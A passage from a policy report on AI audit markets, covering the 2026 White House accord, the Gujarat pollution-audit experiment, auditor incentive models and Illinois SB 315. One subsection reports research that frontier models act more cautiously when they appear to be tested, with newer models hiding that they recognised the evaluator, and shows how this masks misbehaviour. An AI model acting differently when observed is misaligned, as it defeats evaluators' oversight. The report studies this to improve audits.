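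Critics have attacked some evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a movement whose members have long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies. Companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to the work.

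The alternatives also have conflicts of interest. Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers could review one another's models. They would certainly have the skill, but each would have reasons to find fault with a competitor, and few would let a competitor examine their best model. Large contractors such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI systems for clients. Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many evaluations measure only performance and omit matters such as how often a model writes insecure software, a view that would benefit his company if buyers shared it.

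These disputes affect the market even if every evaluator is honest. If half of the relying parties dismiss METR because of its friends and the other half dismiss a contractor because it knows too little about frontier models, a deep evaluation by either will persuade only about half of them. The developer then has less reason to pay for one. Brundage and colleagues propose compulsory disclosure of financial relationships and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Long waiting periods would make auditors more independent, but they would shrink a very small pool of experts.

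### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (owned by Musk's company SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out four layers of control. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. An internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board should receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company acts.

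The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the message to the companies as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House announced some after a meeting with the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

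The companies can hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, even though an auditor needs requirements to check against. The companies also write the standards themselves, so a company could ask its new auditor to help draft them, and the auditor would later be judging its own work.

The accord does guarantee some demand, which providers in a coordination trap can't count on. Six of the richest buyers in the market have said publicly that they will hire an auditor. But they did not promise that the audit would be deep, and four weeks is a short time to choose an auditor and prepare deep access. A large firm with staff to spare may be easier to hire by New Year's Eve than a small group of specialists.

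Avani Desai, the chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, also criticises the accord in *Schellman CEO* (2026) for not specifying who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would profit from rules that required it. Another auditor, who has a similar financial interest, argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones.

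Their criticism doesn't depend on their motives, because Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator who doesn't sell audits, reached much the same conclusion. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) argues that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. New York's law on hiring software had the same weakness, but it at least specified the calculation and required employers to publish the result. Under the accord, the auditor reports to the board committee, so outsiders may never see the auditor's findings.

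The committee is probably the most promising part of the accord. Independent directors can read a confidential report in full and ask why a fault has not been fixed. In financial auditing, however, similar committees have not ended managers' influence over which auditor is hired.

### How quickly does expertise go out of date?

An AI evaluator's tests may be obsolete within months, whereas an accountant who learned to audit a warehouse ten years ago can still do it. The tests become obsolete when they are too easy for new models or don't cover some of those models' abilities. This rapid obsolescence matters more in a market with few buyers.

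Suppose an evaluator spends $1 million on tests for a dangerous capability, and six developers each release two major models a year. If the tests remain useful for three years, the evaluator can use them on 36 models, at about $28,000 each. If they last only six months, it can use them on six models, at about $167,000 each. With 1,000 developers, even tests that lasted six months would cost only $1,000 per model.

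Constant retraining also makes a coordination trap harder to leave. If keeping up with new models raised the annual cost of the specialist team in the earlier example from £1.2 million to £1.8 million, providers would need 90% of buyers to be prepared instead of 60%. Above £2 million, no number of prepared buyers would be enough, and shallow audits would be the only equilibrium. A single large grant would accomplish little, because much of the expertise it bought would soon be out of date.

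Evaluators can spend some of their effort on things that change more slowly. Brundage and colleagues suggest occasional deep reviews of a company's management and safety culture, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and continuous automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. UK AISI reports that the French government's institute advises that evaluators who are short of time, computing power and access should start by asking whether a test would affect a decision.

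The evaluation team also has to keep changing. Chiodo argues that it needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because nobody can audit a role they don't understand. When a developer invents a new kind of training, the evaluation team needs someone who understands it, and at first the only people who do may be the developer's employees.

#### Models that behave differently under test

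A test can also fail because a model's behaviour depends on who appears to be testing it. In August 2026, Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying whom they appeared to be working for. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but the models gave more cautious answers when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had identified the user, but newer models' reasoning no longer does, which makes the change in behaviour harder to spot.

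If an embedded evaluator works on a developer's premises with an employee's account, the model may treat them as an employee and behave more carefully than it will with the public.

Even a skilled evaluator can be misled in this way. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks. An evaluator who gives it 200 tasks has only about a 2% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the model recognises nine out of ten tasks as tests and behaves perfectly in those, the chance of a clean result rises to 67%. The evaluator would need about 2,000 tasks to bring that chance back down to 2%, but wouldn't know to run that many.

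Chiodo's answer is to sample how a model behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that this can't reveal new problems before they occur. Both are right, because records of ordinary use can show whether a test was realistic, but only a test can show how a model would behave in a situation that hasn't come up yet. Evaluators therefore need access to both the model and records of its ordinary use, and the developer has to grant both.

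### Do AI tools make good audits cheaper, or fake ones?

AI can do some of an evaluator's work, such as searching a company's records for contradictions, writing new test tasks and running them overnight. Brundage and colleagues recommend automating audit procedures wherever feasible, and suggest that AI could summarise information that is too sensitive for the company to share directly, which would make deep access easier for the developer to grant. If such tools reduced the price of a specialist team from £1.2 million a year to £800,000, a provider could afford one once 40% of buyers were prepared, instead of 60%.

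The same tools can write a convincing report on tests that never took place. Suppose AI lowers the cost of a deep audit from £200,000 to £80,000 and the cost of a fake one from £20,000 to £2,000. Cheating then saves an auditor £78,000 instead of £180,000, so it is less tempting. Under the earlier reputation formula, with a 10% yearly chance of exposure, the premium needed to keep an auditor honest falls from £200,000 to about £87,000 per audit.

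But the chance of exposure may fall too. The accusations against the compliance company Delve rest largely on the same sentences appearing in hundreds of reports. A language model could have written each report differently, with its own plausible test results and its own small problems. If this lowered the chance of exposure from 10% a year to 4%, the premium would have to rise to about £217,000, which is more than before the tools existed. Peer reviewers who compare five files for copied text would also find none.

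The best protection is to make audits easy to repeat. If auditors have to keep their test tasks and the model's answers, an inspector can rerun a random sample on the same version of the model and check whether the results roughly agree. AI makes this cheap too. The method works best for tests of a model. It works much less well for staff interviews or judgements about a company's culture, which are a large part of what AAL-2 adds to AAL-1.

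Evaluators of frontier developers have a further problem, because the best tools are often made by the companies they are checking. An evaluator that uses Claude to examine Anthropic needs Anthropic's cooperation for the tool as well as for the evaluation, and it has to trust Claude to report faults in Anthropic's work. It could instead use a competitor's model, or run two models from different companies and investigate the cases where their results differ. Anthropic may refuse to let a competitor's model read its confidential records unless the evaluator can run that model on a computer the competitor can't access.

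## Does changing who pays auditors, or what they are rewarded for, raise quality?

In most of the markets described so far, the audited company chooses and pays its own auditor. Many reformers want someone else to pay. The best evidence on whether this would help comes from factories in western India, where economists changed how environmental auditors got work and were paid, then checked whether the auditors told the truth.

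### The Gujarat experiment

In 1995, farmers in the state of Gujarat sued the government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. In response, the state's High Court required factories with a high potential for pollution to have an outside environmental audit every year. According to 3ie (2019), a charity that funds evaluations of development policy, neither the regulator, the factories, the auditors nor civil society felt the system was working.

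Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the air and waste water. The report went to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which could close a factory or cut off its electricity. The rules were strict on paper, and included a limit of three years in a row for an audit firm to serve the same factory and a power for the board to strike off auditors for false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the samples.

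In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the board to test a different audit system over two years. Their sample was the 473 small and medium-sized plants that needed an audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

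Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept them. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. An auditor who invented the readings at ten plants would have had about an 89% chance of having at least one of those plants revisited.

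In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000.

#### What the auditors and factories did

The researchers also repeated readings at some plants audited under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat readings. Most of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, as might be expected if auditors had invented them.

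| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit (all pollutants) | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit.

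Some audit firms, including 15 in the second year, worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system than under the old one. The improvement therefore came from firms that already knew how to measure pollution but had no good reason to do it under the old system, rather than from attracting better auditors.

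Factories under the new system then polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average. Most of the fall was in water pollution, which was 0.3 standard deviations lower. For a common measure of organic waste in water, that would be a fall of about 61 milligrams per litre, or twice the legal limit.

Nearly all of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the board used its powers. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. More honest audits changed behaviour mainly where a bad report had serious consequences.

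The size of the effect on pollution is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the highest readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues believe the high readings are genuine, since other samples from the same plants were also far above average. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

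#### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't show which change made the difference, because every plant under the new system got all of them. There were too few plants to test each change separately.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If auditors received a higher fee but nobody repeated their readings, they could still invent the numbers and keep the extra money. If the board repeated readings but factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would continue to bring in work. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking samples.

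Two further findings suggest that the repeat readings and the bonuses had effects of their own. Reported pollution under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. Under the old system, auditors reported more accurately after one of their clients had received a repeat visit. Neither comparison was randomised, so other causes are possible. Still, both findings are reasons not to change only who pays.

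The board later adopted at least part of the reform. 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, reports that the board approved changes in 2012 and cited the study in a revised scheme in January 2015. The new guidelines require random assignment of auditors, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the four economists' research network. A regulator therefore found random assignment practical, but by the economists' argument it isn't enough without an adequate fee and some checking. They also warned that the benefits could fade, for instance if the people who repeat the readings began to collude with auditors.

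#### Would the same reform work for AI?

Gujarat's old system was so bad that almost any serious checking might have improved it. An AI audit market where most providers already do honest work would have less to gain. The board was also a willing partner, and 3ie cautions that the state's history of court-supervised pollution control is unique.

Measurements are also harder to repeat in AI audits. A second team can measure a chimney's emissions ten days later with the same equipment and expect a similar reading. A second team could also rerun tests of an AI model, but staff interviews and judgements about a company's culture are much harder to repeat. If auditors earned a bonus for matching a second team on those, they might just write what they expect that team to write.

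Assigning auditors at random could even do harm where they differ in skill. In the earlier example of a coordination trap, buyers prepared for deep audits but met expert providers only by chance. Random assignment by a regulator would make this permanent, because prepared buyers could no longer seek out experts. The regulator would first have to test providers' ability, for instance by planting faults for them to find, and then choose at random among those that passed.

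An AI auditor also has to learn how a company's systems work before it can find much. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where an auditor needs time to understand the client. Longer assignments would make audits better informed but would also give the auditor and the company more time to become friendly.

### What should the reward depend on?

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, use a mathematical model to argue that a government that paid AI auditors for each fault they found would drive good auditors out of the market.

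In the model, AI companies race in pairs to bring new technology to market. A company that neglects safety moves faster but risks a disaster. Each auditor decides whether to invest in good tools and staff, and the companies see this decision before they choose how safely to work. A high-quality auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and the company then has to slow down, while a low-quality auditor never catches one. The government can't tell the two kinds of auditor apart.

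In the model, an auditor loses 1 on each company it audits at high quality and breaks even on each it audits at low quality. One unit of money is therefore the profit an auditor gives up by auditing one company well. Without a reward, every auditor chooses low quality.

The government can offer one of two rewards, each worth 1.2. A bounty incentive pays the auditor only when it catches an unsafe company. A vigilant incentive pays every auditor, but the government takes the money back if the auditor failed to catch an unsafe company. In the published version, *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024), bounty incentives become "adversarial" incentives, but the payments are the same. The auditor's profit depends on how companies behave:

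| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only under a high-quality auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

Suppose companies work safely only when they face a high-quality auditor. Under the bounty, a high-quality auditor has safe clients, so it finds nothing to report and earns −1. A low-quality auditor has unsafe clients but can't catch them, so it earns 0. All auditors therefore choose low quality, and companies remain unsafe. Raising the bounty wouldn't help, because a high-quality auditor would never collect it.

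Under the vigilant incentive, the high-quality auditor keeps its reward and earns 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. The low-quality auditor missed unsafe companies, so it loses its reward and earns 0, which now makes high quality the better choice.

#### How large must the reward be?

A low-quality auditor may catch some unsafe companies by luck or with standard tests. Let *q* be its chance of catching one, and let *g* be the reward. Companies race in pairs, so an auditor that faces two unsafe companies keeps its reward only if it catches both, which has a probability of *q*². High quality pays better if

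−1 + *g* > *gq*², which means *g* > 1/(1 − *q*²).

If low-quality auditors catch no unsafe companies, the reward only has to exceed 1, the cost of doing the job well. If they catch half, it has to exceed 1.33, because they lose the reward less often. The paper's reward of 1.2 is enough as long as *q*, the share of unsafe companies they catch, is below about 0.41.

The vigilant incentive doesn't always lead to high quality. When companies are always safe, a low-quality auditor keeps the full reward of 1.2 without doing any work. Auditors may then become complacent, and some companies will start to take risks again. Bova and colleagues simulate a market in which auditors and companies gradually copy their more successful peers, and find that some auditors remain low-quality for this reason. When companies are always unsafe, even a high-quality auditor usually misses at least one of the two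 companies and loses its reward. The reward would then have to exceed about 2.8 to make high quality worthwhile.

#### Who discovers what the auditor missed?

The payments in the model depend on the government always finding out when an auditor has missed an unsafe company. Bova and colleagues accept that the government would have to be able to monitor AI companies independently, but a government that could find every failure itself would need auditors much less.

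We can relax the assumption. Suppose low-quality auditors catch nothing and the government discovers a missed failure with probability *k*. A low-quality auditor then keeps the reward with probability 1 − *k*, and high quality pays better if

−1 + *g* > *g*(1 − *k*), which means *g* > 1/*k*.

| Chance that the government discovers a missed failure | Minimum reward | Minimum reward if high quality costs £100,000 more per audit |
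|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | £100,000 |
| 50% | 2 | £200,000 |
| 20% | 5 | £500,000 |
| 2% | 50 | £5 million |

The paper's reward of 1.2 works only if the government discovers at least 83% of missed failures. Reputation, too, disciplines an auditor only if someone exposes bad work.

Random re-checks, as in Gujarat, are a cheaper way to discover failures than waiting for disasters. The Gujarat bonus also avoided the main fault of a bounty. It paid auditors for reporting readings that matched the re-check, whether the plant was clean or dirty, so an auditor whose clients had all stopped polluting could still earn the full bonus.

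#### Faults that nobody intended

The case against bounties also assumes that companies choose to be unsafe and change their behaviour when a good auditor arrives. But a vendor of hiring software may not know that its tool is biased, so the bias would still be there for a good auditor to find.

In the earlier hiring-tool example, ten of every 100 tools had serious faults. Deep audits found eight of them and shallow audits found two, so deep audits cost about $667,000 more for each additional fault found. A bounty would have to be at least that large to make deep audits worthwhile for auditors. A vigilant reward would have to be just as large, because deep auditors would lose it in 2% of audits and shallow ones in 8%, the same six-point difference. But for every 100 tools, the government would pay the bounty only eight times, for a total of $5.3 million, and the vigilant reward 98 times, for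 a total of $65 million.

A returnable deposit from the auditor would have the same effect as a reward for vigilance and would cost the government less. But an auditor with 20 clients would have to tie up over $13 million, which would exclude most small specialists.

So bounties may suit accidental faults better. Many technology companies already pay outside researchers to report security flaws. Bova et al. accept that these programmes work, but point out that companies run them voluntarily and seldom face punishment for what researchers find. If a regulator began to penalise companies based on the reports, the incentives would be closer to those in the model. Bounties also give auditors a reason to exaggerate what they find.

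In the model, paying 20% of the reward as a bounty is enough to undermine a vigilant scheme. The same problem can arise without an official bounty if buyers or regulators rank auditors by how many faults they report, because an auditor whose clients have become careful will fall in the rankings.

#### Other limits of the model

The main version of the model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. With only ten companies, the companies behave more erratically and auditing brings smaller benefits, which is discouraging for the evaluation of frontier developers. Reducing the number of auditors to ten makes no difference, but we can learn little from this because the model leaves out competition between auditors.

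Bova and colleagues' model also leaves out bribery and favours, a more surprising omission in a model of auditing. They admit that a company racing for a large prize could offer an auditor more than the government does. In Gujarat, the most accurate auditors earned only about $350 more per audit than the least accurate. A frontier developer that stood to lose $50 million from a delayed release could easily outbid that bonus, perhaps with only a promise of future work.

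A government could fine auditors for negligence as well as withdrawing their reward. Bova and colleagues find that a high enough fine eliminates low-quality auditing except where the risks are very small. But even careful auditors miss some faults, and they might leave the market if they were fined for those misses.

Better auditing doesn't always improve outcomes in the model, either. If the technology is fairly safe and precautions slow development, good auditors can delay products that people would be better off having sooner. Bova and colleagues find that private auditors cause less of this harm than a government regulator that is equally able to detect unsafe companies, because private auditors stop investing where they can't deter anyone.

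### Who else could pay?

Brundage and colleagues list several ways to fund audits other than payment by the developer. These include payment by insurers, by business customers in high-stakes fields, from a fund run by a regulator, or through a levy on the industry. Brundage and colleagues find little evidence on how well any of these works and don't yet recommend one, but they think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention.

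#### Insurers

An insurer that pays for an audit has reason to want an accurate one, because it will have to pay claims if the auditor misses something. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, point out that assurance providers have much less money at stake than insurers. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, and some of his many co-authors work for insurers and brokers. They would gain if businesses bought more cover, but the history they cite is encouraging.

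In 1894, insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with the fire hazards of electrical equipment. The laboratory researched the risks, wrote standards and certified products. Its mark became a test of whether equipment was insurable, and lawmakers later wrote it into law. Insurers paid for burnt buildings, so they learned quickly when a product was dangerous.

Many harms from AI are less likely to produce a claim. Suppose an insurer covers 100 of the hiring tools described earlier. Deep audits would cost it $4 million more than shallow ones and catch six more faults. If each missed fault had a 20% chance of leading to a $2 million claim, those six faults would cost the insurer $2.4 million on average, so it would choose shallow audits. If the chance were 50%, the faults would cost $6 million on average and the insurer would choose deep audits. Rejected applicants who never learn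 that the software was biased make no claims, so the insurer has little reason to look for that bias.

Many insurers don't yet charge for AI risk. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) was in policies that neither mentioned nor priced it. Nearly half of Lloyd's of London underwriters in one survey thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies, which removes those insurers' reason to pay for audits.

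Insurers also have less reason to prevent the worst disasters. If a policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident causes $1 billion or $100 billion of damage. Trout and colleagues think that private insurers could cover catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars, but that governments would have to cover most of the cost of larger ones. Insurers also price most risks from past claims, which are a poor guide when the technology changes every few months.

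Insurance therefore looks most promising for businesses whose AI systems can cause losses that are visible, frequent and not too large, for example when a customer-service agent promises refunds the company doesn't owe. It looks least promising for diffuse harms like bias and for catastrophic risks.

#### A fund run by a regulator

A public fund would be closest to the Gujarat experiment. The regulator could choose the auditor, so companies could no longer shop for a lenient one. It could also set the fee, order re-checks and take account of harm to people who have no contract with the developer.

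However, the regulator would have to know what a good audit costs. The researchers in Gujarat could base their fee on the board's price list for pollution samples, but nobody has a similar list for a deep evaluation of a new AI model. If the fee is too low, specialists will stay away or do shallow work, and if it is generous but nobody checks the results, auditors can skimp on the work and keep the difference.

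Regulators can also neglect audits they don't trust. Before the experiment, Gujarat's board gave most audit reports only a cursory review. Public funding is also vulnerable to politics, as recent cuts at the American board that inspects accountants show. A regulator that loses its budget can't pay for deep audits, even if every company is willing to accept them.

#### An industry levy

A levy would spread the cost across the industry and could give auditors a steady income that no single developer controls. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could pay for a substantial expansion of AI auditing. For example, a levy of 0.05% on combined revenue of $100 billion would raise $50 million a year, which could support six evaluators with budgets of $8 million each. Like donations, a levy would let evaluators hire specialists in advance.

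But someone has to decide which auditors receive the levy money. If developers control the body that collects it, they can favour lenient auditors together, just as each might have done alone. A voluntary levy would also tempt each developer to let the others pay. A compulsory levy with an independent board would avoid both problems, but the board could still waste money if it paid every auditor the same amount regardless of quality.

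Business customers would have similar trouble sharing the cost. A bank or hospital that relies on a model could suffer directly from a fault, so it has good reason to want a careful audit. But once one hospital has paid for an audit and published the result, the others can use it for free.

#### Payment does not guarantee access

An AI auditor paid by outsiders could be more independent but less well informed, since a contract with the company may give the auditor private information, as it perhaps did for bond-rating agencies. Outside payers have different ways to secure access to that information. An insurer can refuse to cover a developer that won't open its records, but this works only if the developer wants the insurance. A regulator may be able to demand access by law. A levy fund has no such power of its own, so developers would have to agree to grant access when they joined, and the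 fund would need some way to penalise any that later refused.

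## Can legal mandates, accreditation and public purchasing move the market?

Unlike insurers and levy funds, governments can make audits compulsory, force companies to open their records, decide who may work as an auditor, and refuse to buy AI that nobody has examined. American states began using some of these powers on frontier developers in 2026, and Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest ones from January 1, 2028. Whether such measures raise quality depends on what is wrong with the market, because a measure that fixes one fault can leave others in place.

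### Matching the measure to the fault

A mandate for "an audit" increases the number of audits but not necessarily their depth. Suppose a law requires 100 vendors to have an annual audit. A shallow one costs £20,000 and a deep one £100,000. If customers and regulators treat both reports alike, a vendor that only wants to comply will choose the shallow one and save £80,000. If all 100 do so, the law adds £2 million a year to the market for shallow audits and gives providers a reason to produce them more cheaply. New York City's law on hiring software had much the same effect.

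Public purchasing can do more, because the government becomes a customer that can read the report and reject a poor one. In the earlier coordination trap example, providers would invest in specialists once more than 60% of buyers had prepared for deep audits. Suppose only 30% have prepared, and the government announces that it will buy only from companies that have. If 40% of companies sell to the government, and 30% of those had already prepared, the overall share rises to 58%. Providers would still lose money on specialists, and the government's suppliers would have prepared for nothing. If 45% of companies sell to the government, the share reaches 61.5%, and the market can move to deep audits.

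A government needs far fewer suppliers to support a specialist audit team if it also directs them to good providers. A specialist team in that example covered its costs with 12 prepared clients, so one ministry with 12 AI suppliers could support a team by accepting audits only from providers that have proven their ability. Brundage and colleagues suggest that public buyers specify the level of assurance, the risks to examine and the accreditation the auditor needs, with the strictest terms in fields such as health and defence. They admit that public purchasing can't influence frontier developers that sell nothing to governments. It would also fail if purchasing officers accepted audit reports without reading them, as some customers do with SOC 2.

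Accreditation helps buyers who want deep audits but can't tell which providers offer them. It works only if the accreditor can tell. Suppose an accreditor gives each applicant ten tools to audit, each with one planted fault, and accredits applicants that find at least six of the faults. If deep auditors find 80% of faults and shallow ones 20%, as in the hiring example, about 97% of deep auditors and fewer than 1% of shallow ones would pass. An accreditor that only read the auditors' manuals might accredit every applicant.

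Training subsidies make sense where customers already ask for thorough work but can't find anyone to do it, which may be the case in banking and healthcare. Elsewhere, newly trained auditors would end up checking documents or moving into consulting.

### What Illinois will demand of auditors

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The governor signed it in July 2026. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year.

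| | What the act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, including its own framework | How strict the framework has to be |
| Competence | Demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety | Who decides whether an auditor is competent |
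| Independence | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings | Whether selling the developer other services counts as a financial interest |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published | Whether the auditor may test the model or interview staff |
| Publication | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving it | Who checks the redactions |
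| Liability | Fines for the developer of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Any penalty for a careless auditor |

Besides giving a verdict, the report must describe the auditor's method and the kind of information the auditor reviewed, assess the developer's internal controls in detail, disclose conflicts of interest and name everyone who took part. The lead auditor must sign it. A careful reader could therefore often tell whether the auditor investigated or only read policies, which is an improvement on New York's tables of ratios.

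The standard that developers are audited against is weaker. The act lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, such as how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities and how it protects unreleased models from theft, but the developer decides what to promise on each. One developer might promise five specific tests before every release, and another might promise "appropriate" testing. The second would pass its audit more easily and be safer from fines, because a developer that breaks its own framework violates the act. Brundage and colleagues describe the same gap in AI regulation generally, where most rules require a company to have a safety policy but contain few substantive standards for judging it.

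The rules on confidentiality could make bad audits hard to detect. A developer may restrict the auditor's note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. This protects secrets, but it might leave an Illinois auditor with few working papers to show an inspector. Inspectors caught the audit firm BF Borgers by reading its working papers. The developer must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use plus five years, but nobody has to keep the evidence behind it. One solution would be to store the auditor's notes securely at the developer's office, where an inspector could read them later.

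The state may also have limited information. Its attorney general and emergency management agency receive a redacted report, and even when asked, the developer may withhold trade secrets and security details. The attorney general might have to judge from that report whether the developer broke the law. Only the attorney general can seek fines over audits and safety frameworks, and the act gives the public no right to sue over violations. The maximum fine for a first violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest developer the act covers.

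Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the new Illinois audits to those under other laws, including the EU's Digital Services Act. The EU law is stricter about auditor independence, with two limits that Illinois lacks. An auditor can't do the yearly audit of a very large online platform if it sold that platform related services in the previous 12 months, and it can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

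#### Who will do the work?

CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* notes that the act leaves open who will conduct the audits. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from accounting. Accountants know how to gather and document evidence but usually not how to test a frontier model, while the reverse is true of specialist evaluators. An accounting firm might meet the competence requirement by contracting with a handful of experts. The act allows those experts either to design the audit or merely to answer the accountants' questions, and the choice would greatly affect the audit's depth.

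Brundage and colleagues favour teams that combine large firms with specialists, but warn that responsibility can become diluted in such teams, as happened when a certifier hired a contractor to inspect the Karachi factory.

### Other states, Congress and Europe

No other American state yet requires a yearly audit of frontier developers. Under California's and New York's existing frontier laws, developers must describe how they use outside evaluators but don't have to hire an auditor, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*.

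California's governor signed two further laws on September 9, 2026. They create a framework for organisations that assess AI and a state register of auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that, from 2029, unregistered auditors may not perform certain audits. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, which campaigns for such laws and advised legislators on them, expects a licensing bill in early 2027.

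| Law | What it does about auditors | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires yearly audits of the largest developers | Signed, with audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Sets criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" | Signed, in effect from January 1, 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | Creates a register and bars unregistered auditors from audits needed to comply with state law | Signed, with the register due by January 1, 2029 |
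| Virginia HB 797 | Orders a study of how to license auditors | Enacted, with no licensing law yet |

These laws don't fit together well. Illinois will require audits a year before California has to finish its register of auditors, and Illinois auditors won't need to be on it. California will have registered auditors, but its frontier law doesn't require yearly audits. SB 813's framework is voluntary, according to the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney. Its requirements on expertise, methods and independence could help customers who already want a good auditor, but it gives other companies little reason to hire one.

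Congress has passed no comparable law, although CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* includes federal bills in its overview of recent proposals. The Illinois act already lets a developer comply by following a designated federal rule instead, provided that the rule requires audits at least substantially equivalent to the act's own.

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check before sale that a high-risk system meets the law's requirements. But the company that makes the system usually does the check itself. Hiring software counts as high-risk, yet the vendor in the earlier example could assess its own tool and sell it in Paris without anyone else having examined it. An outside body is required mainly for some biometric systems and for products such as medical devices, which already needed outside checks. The assessment requirements were due to begin applying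 in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them because the supporting standards were late.

### Why Britain chose to build a profession

In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government considered three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance. It could certify individual auditors, certify the processes they use (such as a method for bias testing), or accredit the firms. It chose to start by certifying individuals.

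The government's main objection to certifying processes was that the methods are still changing. A certificate might suggest that experts agree on a method when they don't, and would discourage a firm from updating its method. Certification can also be slow and expensive. The government cited a 2021 survey on the Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying the security of computer products, in which approval took six months to a year on average and many companies stayed out because of the cost. The government also thought it would be hard to write one set of requirements for accrediting assurance firms because their services differ so much, and few suitable standards existed.

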